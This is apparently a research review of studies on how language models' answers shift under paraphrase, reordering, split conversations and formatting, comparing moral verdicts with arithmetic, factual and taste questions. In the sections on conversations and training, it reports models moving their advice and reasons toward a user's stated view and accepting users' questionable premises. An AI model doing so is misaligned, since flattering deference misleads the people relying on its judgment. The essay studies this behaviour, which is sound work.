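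Models can also favour an option because it comes first. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, asked five models which of two names they preferred and showed each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first name 82% of the time. If order had never changed its choice, it would have chosen the first name exactly half the time, because each name came first once. To reach 82%, it must have chosen whichever name came first, in both orders, for at least 64% of pairs. GPT-5 Mini chose the first name 51% of the time, but it chose the first of two fictional cities only 39% of the time.

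Leading questions are different because the added words carry meaning. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, tested them with 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one, a person wants to bring a small claims case against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name as the defendant. Legal experts had classed this as a question about courts. The researchers asked models "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", then repeated both questions with a wrong category, such as consumer law.

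In the multiple-choice version, nine open models scored 55–62% on neutral questions, 70–90% when the question suggested the right answer, and 48–62% when it suggested a wrong one. On yes-or-no questions they averaged 52–61%. A model that always said yes would have scored 50%, because half the questions contained a "not" that reversed the right answer.

One plausible cause is that people usually write "This is X, correct?" when X is true, so "yes" is the likelier continuation. Post-training may strengthen the habit if raters prefer answers that agree with them. Kim and colleagues distinguish this habit from sycophancy, a term they reserve for cases where a model gives way to social pressure such as an expressed opinion or pushback. In their test, the model accepts an assumption built into the question. Some of their cases may also be less clear than the answer key suggests, since a dispute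 with a shop is arguably a consumer matter as well.

### Information spread over a conversation

Laban and Hayashi's main experiment tested a different kind of change, in which the model receives the same information over several messages. In one of their math problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The answer is five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages add the details one at a time. A model that receives the 20 an hour and the 60 before the melting rate may answer three hours, and that wrong answer is then part of the text it has to continue.

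Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, splitting a task across several messages lowered performance by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the math problems fell from 91.7% to 70.7%. Rewording explains little of this, because models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original performance. The models also lost little of their ability, since their best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. A gap of around 30 points remained even with the temperature set to zero for both the model and the simulated user. Small differences in an early reply can grow because they change the prompt for every later reply.

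Laban and Hayashi found that models answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, write too much and then rely on what they have written. Repeating all the facts in a final message raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but the model scored 90.9 when it received the same list without any earlier conversation. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of a model's earlier replies by replacing each of them with the single word "Acknowledged". This raised the score by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But in 237 conversations chosen because the model had done worse than it did with the full task, replacing just one reply improved the result in 63.7% of cases. The researchers tried each reply in turn, and these repeated attempts made a chance improvement more likely.

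Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models do worse in multi-turn conversations because they misread what the user wants. The researchers recovered much of the lost performance by having another system rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. People often describe a quarrel over several messages too, so a moral verdict that depends on how they divide up the story may have the same cause.

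### Mathematics

Arithmetic is a good test of brittleness because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's values. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on paraphrased questions from two math benchmarks and two factual ones. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, automated checks removed those that seemed to change the meaning, and the models answered with randomness turned off. The researchers classed each answer as correct or incorrect or, on the factual questions only, as declining to answer. Their mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the most common result across all the wordings.

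| Model | GSM8K (school arithmetic) | MATH-500 (harder math) | TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | SimpleQA (obscure facts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4.1% | 6.2% | 13.7% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 15.7% |

The share of questions with any disagreement among the wordings is higher. On school arithmetic, it was 15% for GPT-4.1 and 34% for Llama 3 8B. Faulty paraphrases may account for some of this. Human annotators agreed that the two versions had the same meaning in 92–98% of the pairs they checked, and a single faulty paraphrase is enough to create a disagreement. The mismatch rate is less affected because one faulty paraphrase will rarely change the most common result.

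Thomas and Thomas (2026), in *FormInv*, show that faulty paraphrases can be a serious problem. They took 103 theorems whose statements the proof checker Lean had verified, and asked nine models whether each statement was true. They then restated the theorems in up to eight ways, for example by turning "√x ≥ 0" into "0 ≤ √x" or by replacing the word "prime" with its definition. To catch bad restatements, they looked for ones that most models rejected after accepting the original. They audited 15 restatements from one category, which changed connectives such as "if and only if", and found that 47% did not mean the same as the original. The same check on a published benchmark found only four bad paraphrases in 129 groups, but removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

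Their main measure covers only theorems that a model judges correctly in the original form, so it excludes flips on theorems that the model couldn't judge. Of the 43 theorems that all nine models got right, DeepSeek V3 changed its answer to at least one restatement for 4.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 41.9%. These rates look high compared with those of Faghih and colleagues because each theorem had about six restatements, and a single changed answer was enough for the theorem to count. If changes were independent across restatements, the rate per restatement would be about 9% for Haiku and less than 1% for DeepSeek.

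The models also had different weaknesses. Claude Sonnet failed 16.7% of the restatements that reversed a comparison, while GPT-4o failed none. GPT-4o did worse than Claude when a definition replaced a term. A model's flip rate therefore depends partly on which edits the experimenter chooses.

Leang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harder problems in *MAGENTA* by paraphrasing the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition. K2-Horizon-375B fell from 90.0% to 86.7%, a loss of one problem, and its 7-billion-parameter version fell from 80.0% to 70.0%, a loss of three. Ordinary noise could explain at least the first loss. Because these are net changes, some answers may also have gone from wrong to right. Both models scored 100% on both versions of the problems when a system around them translated each answer into Lean, tried to prove it, and sent failures back for correction.

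### Factual and professional questions

In the table, GPT-4.1 is more than four times as unstable on obscure facts as on school arithmetic. Neither subject involves morality, so a difference of this size can arise without conflicting moral sources. GPT-4.1 is probably more stable on arithmetic because it is much more accurate there. It answered 94.0% of the original GSM8K questions correctly but only 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions. Llama 3 8B, which is much weaker at arithmetic, had similar rates in all four columns.

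Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took the most common result across wordings. The result changed on 13.9% of the questions, but gains and losses almost exactly cancelled out.

A model can have a low flip rate without knowing the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B had a mismatch rate of 1.8% on SimpleQA because it declined nearly every question. A model that gave the same evasive reply to every moral dilemma would also have a low flip rate.

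Language models' performance drops more on some professional tasks than on arithmetic when they receive the task in pieces over a conversation. In Laban and Hayashi's experiment, GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0% to 46.0% at writing database queries and from 96.6% to 72.6% at writing code. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that most systems that answer factual questions with the help of search also became less accurate and less reliable when the question arrived as a series of clues, although at least one model kept nearly all of its performance.

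*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on real patients' medical questions and follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, and Claude Haiku's fell from 72.3 to 51.9. But a follow-up is a new question and may be harder, so these drops don't measure instability the way a flip rate does.

Kim and colleagues' leading questions produced the most extreme result. Each case came with about 63 yes-or-no questions, and no model answered all of them correctly for any case. This standard is severe, and models that mostly say yes were bound to fail it. The multiple-choice results are more informative because they show where the errors fall. Llama 3.1 70B answered a full set of misleading questions correctly in 51.5% of cases, whereas independent errors at the same average rate would have produced about 1.5%. Its errors were therefore concentrated in particular cases.

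### Taste and preference

Questions of taste are closer to moral ones because they have no agreed answers. Blumer and colleagues worded their question about names, numbers and cities in 50 ways, such as "Which of these two names do you find more agreeable?" They used a temperature of 1, so they had to separate the effect of wording from chance. Wording explained between 1% and 20% of the variation in choices, depending on the model and subject, while chance explained between 51% and 92%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the effect of wording on names and numbers was too small to distinguish from chance. Flip rates measured at this temperature would mostly reflect chance unless the study also measured how often answers change when the wording stays the same.

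Some wordings still had a large effect. Blumer and colleagues looked for the ranking that best fitted a model's choices between numbers. Only 0.2% of choices contradicted that ranking when the question was which number the model "would put first", but a third did when the question was which one it would "personally fancy". The researchers point out that the first wording leads the model to put the numbers in order, so it is arguably a different question. They couldn't explain the effects of many other wordings.

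Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested newer and stronger models in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a person's tastes to six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and asked about flights, apartments and hotels in two ways. They asked for the most the person would pay for an item, and they asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as attractive as another.

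A model's valuations of two options should be consistent with its direct comparison of them. Suppose a model's estimates are that a $300 flight is worth $400 to a traveller and a $350 flight is worth $500. The first leaves the traveller $100 better off and the second $150, so when asked how much more the second could cost before the two were equally attractive, the model should answer $50. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons.

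Most disagreements were only about amounts, but in some the two methods favoured opposite offers, with both results clearly distinguishable from zero. This happened in one of the 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 (2.1%) and six for Claude Opus 4.8 (12.5%), the lowest and highest rates among the six models. The ranking of the models doesn't mean much, because a model whose answers vary less from run to run will also have more reversals that count as clear. The results show that recent models can reverse their preferences on questions about hotel rooms, even after averaging over repeated runs. They don't show how often a light rewording flips an answer, because the two methods ask for different things.

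Ford and colleagues had no human participants, and people also state inconsistent prices, so the results don't show that models are less consistent than the people whose preferences they are supposed to represent.

### Whether stronger models are steadier

Several results suggest that brittleness shrinks as models improve. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen 3 and found that larger models were more accurate and more consistent. Letting the models reason at length before answering also helped, though many answers still changed. In FormInv's harder set of theorems, restatement affected the two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini, the least. Training can also target brittleness directly. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), such training raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on split tasks from 44.7% to 71.7%, about the same as its score when it received everything at once.

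Conversations are a partial exception. Laban and Hayashi found that strong and weak models lost similar shares of their performance, and that the two reasoning models they tested did no better than the rest. Li and colleagues, who tested five models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, found that models that scored high on complete instructions did not always have small losses when the instructions came in pieces.

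There is little evidence about the best current models, and none of these studies covers the most capable ones released in the autumn of 2026. Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase figures come from models no newer than GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and Kim and colleagues tested their text questions only on open models of up to 70 billion parameters. Leang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 solved every problem in the original 2026 AIME, but they didn't test it on the paraphrases. The most capable models may well almost never flip on school arithmetic, because a model that is always right can't contradict itself.

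That progress may not carry over to moral questions. Developers can reward a model for correct answers in mathematics and programming because software can check them, and each corrected error also removes a potential contradiction. Software can't check answers to moral and aesthetic questions in the same way. A gap in consistency between moral and arithmetic answers could therefore widen as models improve, even if conflicting moral traditions did not cause it.

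### What the brittleness explanation predicts

If general brittleness causes the contradictions, flips should be concentrated on questions where the model has a small margin, meaning that it only slightly favours its leading answer over the next one. The clustering in Kim and colleagues' cases is consistent with this, as is Thomas and Thomas's finding that failures clustered on particular theorems. Both results are only indirect evidence, because they are based on whether answers were right or wrong, not on measured margins. Conflicting moral sources would also concentrate flips on small-margin moral questions, so finding that pattern would not help decide between the two explanations.

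A more distinctive prediction of brittleness is that an edit should have similar effects across subjects. Blumer and colleagues found that a wording that pushed Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the first of two names also tended to push it towards the first of two cities. If brittleness causes moral contradictions, the same wording should push the model towards the first of two answers to a moral dilemma. Models that are unusually fragile on one subject should also tend to be fragile on others. Claude Haiku 4.5 had both the highest flip rate on theorems and the strongest preference for the first name, but two tests of one model are weak evidence.

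If brittleness is the cause, references to moral sources should also have no special effect. A biblical phrase in a prompt should change a verdict no more than an equally long and noticeable phrase with no moral content, and the direction of the change should be unrelated to what the Bible teaches. This is hard to test because a religious phrase may make the question leading by suggesting that the user hopes for a religious answer, and models follow such hints about legal categories and diagnoses too. A verdict that moves toward a tradition's teaching could therefore come from deference to the user rather than a switch between bodies of moral text. Separating the two explanations requires cues that identify a tradition without revealing which verdict the user wants.

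If general brittleness is the cause, effects should be similar in size in every domain, but only among questions that are equally hard for the model, and even then the match may be rough. GPT-5 Mini has almost no preference for the first of two names but clearly favours the second of two cities, and conflicting moral sources can't explain that difference. A moral flip rate a few points above the rate for arithmetic, or even several times as high, is therefore weak evidence for the fragmentation hypothesis, because non-moral subjects differ from one another by that much.

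## How unstable moral verdicts are and what moves them

Researchers have edited stories, changed instructions, reordered reasons, relabelled options and added statements of the user's opinion to measure how language models' moral verdicts change. The effects vary widely, and several of the largest come from changes with no moral content.

### Edits to everyday stories

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, whose Reddit study includes the tea case, had another model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) write eleven altered versions of each post. Three versions made surface edits, two changed the point of view, and six added a persuasion cue, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". The four models they tested gave 35,268 verdicts on the original posts and 129,156 on the altered ones. Each verdict blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, unless the model declined to judge. Two reviewers checked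 100 altered posts and found that all kept the original conflict.

Across all eleven alterations, 12.4% of verdicts flipped. The table gives the rates by type of change. Its last two columns show the results for 100 posts when the researchers changed only the instructions.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Point of view | Persuasion cues | Explanation before verdict | Instructions in system message |
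|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 12.1% | 21.0% | 39.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 21.0% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 10.8% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Surface flips went in both directions about equally often, as chance flips would, which is another reason to treat them as noise. They also clustered in certain posts: 59% of posts had no flips from any model on any surface edit, compared with about 39% expected if the same number of flips had been spread at random. GPT-4.1 is a partial exception. It flipped nearly twice as often as its noise floor, so some of its response to surface edits, such as a change in the weather, is probably real. Its flip rate of 7.3% lies between its rates for paraphrased school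 arithmetic and paraphrased obscure facts. The measures differ, but nothing here suggests a weakness specific to morality.

In every model, changing the point of view flipped verdicts at a rate above the noise floor, and the flips moved from blaming one party towards blaming everyone or no one. In 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same after the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed.

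It is less clear which part of the change mattered. One version retold the story in the third person, about "the main person". The other kept the first-person narrator but removed the forum's jargon, ending with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and the first-person version flipped 21.3%. The models also received different instructions for each version. Most of the effect may therefore come from removing the forum's language or from the new instructions, and less from the change of narrator.

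Both explanations are consistent with this. The forum's users have their own habits of assigning blame, and its jargon is a strong cue to those habits, so removing the jargon could make a model draw more on other moral text. But new instructions could also change the verdicts of a model that is simply brittle. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva add that a retelling can subtly change how deliberate an act seems or how close the people are, and either could reasonably affect a verdict.

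Persuasion cues flipped only slightly more verdicts than surface edits did. Telling the model that other people blamed the narrator had the largest effect, increasing blame by 4.3 percentage points. Sentences in which narrators defended themselves, like the one added to the tea story, also increased blame, by 1.9 points. A model that just agreed with its user would have blamed the narrator less. The researchers suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious. If so, the models were responding to evidence about the narrator, which neither conflicting moral sources nor general brittleness particularly predicts.

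### Why "no one at fault" is the most fragile verdict

Verdicts flipped 54.0% of the time when the model had said no one was at fault, 50.6% when it had said everyone was, 29.8% when it had blamed the narrator, and 8.9% when it had blamed the other party.

The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Models blamed the other party in 55.6% of the original posts, so these four rates would imply an overall flip rate of about 18% or more, not 12.4%. The paper also gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2% in one passage. But when the researchers changed the instructions, "no one at fault" was again the verdict most likely to change, and blaming the other party was the least likely.

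One likely reason is that these posts contain no clear wrongdoing, so the model only narrowly favours clearing both people, and a slightly less sympathetic reading of either one is enough to produce blame. The verdict is also uncommon. If a model mostly blames the other party, an occasional "no one at fault" is more likely to be partly luck, and a second answer will tend to return to the usual verdict. Most flips did end with the other party at fault.

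Repeated runs support the idea that verdicts flip more easily when the margin between them is small. The researchers asked the models for 15 verdicts on each of 200 unaltered posts and measured how much they varied. The predicted chance that an edit would flip a verdict was 15–25%, depending on the model, for posts where the model's verdicts hardly varied, and 35–55% for posts where they varied a lot. Conflicting moral sources and general brittleness would both produce this pattern.

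Across the four models in this study, 58% of flips changed whether the narrator was to blame, so these full reversals occurred in about 7% of verdicts on altered posts. The other flips left that judgment unchanged, such as a change from "the other party" to "no one", which clears the narrator both times. Full reversals made up 28% of GPT-4.1's flips and 78% of Qwen's.

### Changes in how the question is put

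Developers can put instructions in the user's message or in a system message, a separate field for standing instructions. Moving the same instructions from one to the other changed 22.5% of verdicts. This is some of the study's best evidence for general brittleness, because the move adds no moral vocabulary and no information about the case.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. This result is more ambiguous because the opening of the explanation may favour one moral source and influence the verdict, or the model may reach a better-considered verdict by reasoning first.

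Verdicts changed most when the models received the post with no instructions. Their replies then implied a different verdict 55% of the time. Part of this is due to the change of task, since models that aren't asked to judge tend to offer support and practical advice. Without instructions, 21.0% of the replies to unaltered posts contained no verdict, and the share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. The verdicts were also harder to identify, because another model had to infer them from the advice. Two human annotators who tried the same task on a sample agreed only 66.1% of the time.

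Instructions clearly affect verdicts, but they may not affect them more than point of view does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that instructions matter more than any edit to the story, but their comparison favours that conclusion. They tested instructions on a sample with equal numbers of the four main verdicts, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the full set blamed the other party, a type of verdict that is unusually stable. The sample therefore had a larger share of fragile cases, and its noise floor was probably above 8.3% as well.

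Longer reasoning did not eliminate the instability. Four models that reason at length before answering, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on this sample. The models that showed their reasoning rechecked their conclusions most often on the dilemmas where verdicts were least stable, which suggests that rechecking was a sign of a hard case and did not make verdicts consistent.

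### Order, length and the user's opinion

Newer models show similar problems in conversation. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro. They used 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI agent might face, each with one reason for acting and one against. In one dilemma, a person who needs supplies for a charity event and has a small budget notices that a shop's cheap goods come from sweatshops.

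The simulated user gave the two reasons in either order, in one message or two, and then asked, "So what do I do?" Another model scored the advice on a nine-point scale from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Reversing the order of the reasons changed whether the tested model recommended the action in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the reasons across two messages changed it in 10–24%.

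On average, the last reason had more influence, but this effect was significant only when the reasons arrived in separate messages. General brittleness is a simpler explanation than the idea that the latest reason gives more weight to the moral source it comes from, because the user supplies the same two reasons in every version and the snowball problem showed a similar weakness in arithmetic.

Some of these reversals are probably due to chance or scoring errors. Tennant and colleagues set the temperature to zero but ran each conversation with only one random seed, so they could not measure how often verdicts change by chance. The judging model's scores exactly matched those of human raters in 86% of the responses they checked. Chance and scoring errors could not, however, explain the consistent advantage of the last reason.

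To test the influence of the user's opinion, the researchers had the assistant ask, "Well, what do you think you should do?" The user then supported or opposed the action. The final advice from GPT-5.4 Pro and the two Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points. The scale has nine values spanning two points, so the average shift was 2–6.5% of its length, and even the largest was only about half the gap between adjacent values. These percentages measure how far the advice moved, not how often it flipped. Some individual cases moved by up to 1.5 points. The user's view had no significant effect on Claude Opus 4.6.

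The three models also changed their justifications. After the user stated a view, replies more often contained language that vindicated it, especially in the next message. Tennant and colleagues call this moral deliberative sycophancy, meaning that a model adapts its reasons as well as its verdict to the user. This makes justifications weaker evidence of a switch between moral sources, because new moral vocabulary may only support what the user already wanted to do.

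Remarks about the weather and writing a new message entirely in capital letters had no such effect, but relevant new information moved the advice by up to 0.66 points. The models therefore distinguished fairly well between relevant and irrelevant content, even though they were sensitive to how it was arranged. This counts against a crude version of the brittleness explanation, in which every change to a prompt is equally disruptive. Remarks about the weather may still have flipped some verdicts, because the researchers compared average scores, and flips in opposite directions would cancel out.

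### Labels, layout and the word "yes"

Formatting changes alone can also alter moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must kill one of two groups of people or animals. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". Replacing these labels with "(A)" and "(B)" changed 19.8% of the answers from Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this test. Printing the label "Case 2" before "Case 1" changed 36.7%. Across 16 formats, the model gave the same answer every time for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Smaller models were much less consistent, and Llama 2 7B did not give the same answer every time for any dilemma.

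These models are old, and the experiment didn't measure how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated, even though it used a temperature of 0.6. Some of the smaller effects, such as the 10.9% of answers that changed when two vertical bars separated the instructions from the cases, may therefore be mostly chance, though chance is less likely to explain the larger effects.

A preference for a label can also look like a moral value. An earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto used the same kind of dilemma to compare models' moral preferences with people's. Oh and Demberg found that the study's software had put the option that spares the larger group under "Case 1" about three times as often as under "Case 2". A model that favoured "Case 1" for no moral reason would therefore have appeared to prefer saving more lives. When Oh and Demberg balanced the options across the two labels, several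 of the reported preferences changed or disappeared.

Oh and Demberg also gave the models cases with an obvious answer, in which the car could either kill people or spare them. With the "Case" labels, Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 99.4% of the time on average, but it was correct in all 16 formats for only 64.5% of these cases. Conflicting moral traditions are unlikely to explain the failures, since no tradition in the training text is likely to favour killing people who could be spared. Many of the failures occurred when option B was printed before option A, an unfamiliar layout that reduced accuracy to 79.2%.

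The gap between 64.5% on the easy cases and 12.6% on the dilemmas fits two explanations equally well. Conflicts between values may make answers less stable, or the model may be generally brittle and change its answer more often on dilemmas because they leave it a smaller margin between answers. Both sets of cases are moral, so the comparison can't separate an effect of morality from an effect of difficulty.

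Yes-no questions produce a contradiction that looks more serious. A model may answer no when asked whether it approves of an act, and no again when asked separately whether it opposes the same act. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, traced such answers to several causes. The experiment covered about 1.35 million answers from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models to questions on 20 established moral dilemmas.

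An ordinary "yes" is a particular word, usually appears first in the list of options, and affirms what the question proposes. Huang separated the first two features by asking matched questions about approving and opposing an act and by reversing the printed order of "yes" and "no". To isolate the third, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B and varied which label stood for the affirmative answer. If a model still tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, neither the word nor its position could explain this tendency.

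Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning turned off, had a bias of −0.91 on a scale where −1 means always answering "no". The words used as answer labels accounted for −0.70 and their order for −0.21. With neutral labels, the model had no clear preference for affirming or rejecting. Its apparent moral contradictions therefore came almost entirely from a preference for the word "no" and for one answer position.

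GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had the opposite problem. Its bias on ordinary yes-no questions was only −0.08, but with neutral labels its preference for affirming was 0.42. A bias toward the word "no" had apparently cancelled out this preference in the ordinary questions. In a test that only compared "Do you approve?" with "Do you oppose?", Luna would have ranked among the most consistent models. Longer reasoning reduced many of these biases but not all, and Luna's preference for affirming was still 0.22 at the highest reasoning level tested.

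Huang also measured how strongly each model favoured one course of action, using numerical ratings instead of yes-no answers. The biases were largest where the ratings were nearly balanced and disappeared where the model clearly favoured one side. This is more direct evidence about margins than the clustering of errors in law, medicine or mathematics, because Huang measured the model's leaning separately from its contradictory answers. The result is still consistent with both conflicting moral sources and general brittleness.

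The ratings themselves were fairly stable under changes of wording, scale and order. When models answered in their own words, two other models that classified the replies agreed on 99.3% of them, and the positions in those replies correlated strongly with the ratings (a median of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The models seem to have had a reasonably steady view of most of these dilemmas even when their yes-no answers contradicted each other. Contradictions of this kind therefore leave little for the fragmentation hypothesis to explain. But Huang never changed the text of the stories. The models had also probably seen many of these dilemmas during training, and their views may be less steady on everyday quarrels they haven't seen.

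### Training a model to be consistent

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, provide evidence that these contradictions don't all come from one underlying weakness. If they did, training that reduced one kind should reduce the others. They trained Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, to argue about 156 dilemmas from classic novels. A logic program had checked that in each dilemma, no action could satisfy both duties. The model argued every dilemma from five ethical frameworks, including Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics.

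The model wrote eight answers to each prompt and then judged them against each other in pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and if its preference depended on the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won most often. The researchers hoped that learning to argue well would also teach the model to judge well.

They then tested the model on dilemmas it had not trained on. Reversing the order of the options flipped 14.3% of its verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas before training and 6.6% afterwards. Its advice also became more direct, using "must" and "should" more often.

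But after training for consistent arguments, the model became more likely to accept a questionable premise in a user's account. It did so in 5.2% of replies before training and 7.5% afterwards by its own scoring, and a larger model's scores for the same replies also showed an increase. Accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. In another test, training hardly changed how often the model gave opposite verdicts on the same conflict. When the model was given each side's account, it sided with the narrator both times in 45.3% of cases before training and 44.0% afterwards.

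The improvement in order effects did not extend to every task either. When the model chose the better of two arguments, changing their order altered its preference in 29.9% of cases before training and 38.5% afterwards. These were not moral dilemmas matched with the others, so the result is only weak evidence about morality. It does suggest that sensitivity to order isn't a single trait that rises or falls across all tasks. Anyone who attributes moral contradictions to general brittleness therefore has to allow for several kinds of brittleness, which training can change separately.

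The result also counts against the fragmentation hypothesis. The researchers taught the model to argue from five rival frameworks and did nothing to make one of them dominant, yet order flips fell by more than half. Showing the untrained model four worked examples reduced order flips even more, to 2.1%. Four examples can't remove the conflicting moral text that a model has learned, so at least for order effects, how the model has learned to answer seems to matter more than whether its sources agree. The hypothesis could still hold if the examples taught the model to settle on one source, but the experiment offers no direct evidence that they did.

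The examples lowered the rate of siding with both narrators to 26.8%, but also raised the acceptance of users' premises to 29.0%. All of these figures come from one small model, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues ran each version of the training only once. However, two variants, one of which used synthetic dilemmas, also reduced order flips without reducing sycophancy.

### The missing non-moral comparison

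None of these measurements shows that moral verdicts are less stable than other verdicts of similar difficulty. In their main experiments, van Nuenen and Sachdeva, Tennant and colleagues, Oh and Demberg, and Huang used only moral cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also used a non-moral task, judging arguments, but it differs from their dilemmas in too many other ways to serve as a matched control.

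In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, a study with a small matched control, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked nine models what they would deal with first in a minor emergency. In one case, a healthy cat jumps from a table towards a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor, and there is time to redirect only one. The cat is in little danger, but models often chose it. In the control version, a rubber ball replaces the cat.

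The researchers gave each prompt to each model four times. DeepSeek V4 Pro made no contradictory choices on 64.9% of the main prompts and 90.0% of the control prompts. The figures were 62.5% and 100% for GLM 5.3 Flash, and 92.3% and 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models were less consistent when a living creature was involved, even though the physical situation was similar.

This result is suggestive, but the experiment used 285 main prompts and only ten control prompts. It also measured variation between identical runs, not flips after a change of wording. Most importantly, the control questions were easier. These three models chose the fragile object in 95–100% of their control answers, so they had little room to contradict themselves. A difference in margin could again explain the result without any special effect of morality.

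Another set of ten prompts shows that an animal's presence alone does not make verdicts unstable. When Li and colleagues put the cat in serious danger and let the cup fall towards a padded box, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6 Sol were consistent on every prompt, and GLM was consistent on 90%. Verdicts were unstable when a rule about protecting living things favoured one choice and the likely damage favoured the other.

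The researchers then tested the rule's influence by editing the models' reasoning. Inserting the principle that people or animals come before property made models choose the living creature 19 to 38 percentage points more often. Reminders of the physical facts moved choices towards the object by only 0.7 to 5.2 points. When models had written the principle themselves, neutralising it reduced choices of the living creature by about 10 to 15 points. Paraphrasing it did not reduce them, so the effect in this experiment depended on the principle's moral content rather than its exact wording.

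The effect of inserting a moral principle is closer to what the source explanation predicts than anything in the studies of labels and layout. But the insertion is a relevant edit, because it gives the model a reason to change its answer. The principle that living things matter more than property is also common to many moral traditions. Its effect on these models is evidence of a conflict between two considerations, which could arise within a single tradition as easily as between two traditions.

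## How to compare moral with non-moral questions fairly

GPT-4.1 changed 3.1% of its results when researchers paraphrased school arithmetic questions, and 7.3% of its verdicts when other researchers made surface edits to Reddit posts. These rates don't show that the model is less stable on moral questions, because the two experiments differ in almost every respect besides the subject.

The arithmetic questions were edited more heavily than the moral ones. Faghih and colleagues rewrote whole arithmetic questions and discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva edited the moral questions only by removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail or adding an irrelevant sentence of at most 20 tokens.

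The answer options and the scoring differ too. Arithmetic results are either right or wrong, while Reddit verdicts fall into five categories, and any move between them counts as a flip. Only 28% of GPT-4.1's flips changed whether the narrator was to blame. If that share holds for surface edits, the 7.3% flip rate for those edits falls to about 2%. The arithmetic figure uses the most common result across all wordings, which hides occasional failures. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original wordings and averaged 89.7% across all of them, so a wording picked at random must change the result at least 4.3% of the time. After these two adjustments, arithmetic looks less stable than moral judgment. The adjusted comparison is no more trustworthy than the original, but it shows that scoring alone can determine which subject looks worse.

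Faghih and colleagues turned randomness off, while the Reddit study used a temperature of 0.4, at which GPT-4.1 had a noise floor of 3.9%. Subtracting that from the 7.3% flip rate leaves 3.4 points, close to the arithmetic figure, although the noise floor and the flip rate aren't measured in quite the same way. The arithmetic was also easy for the model and came from a benchmark that has been public since 2021, whereas Van Nuenen and Sachdeva chose posts from early 2025 partly so that models were less likely to have trained on them.

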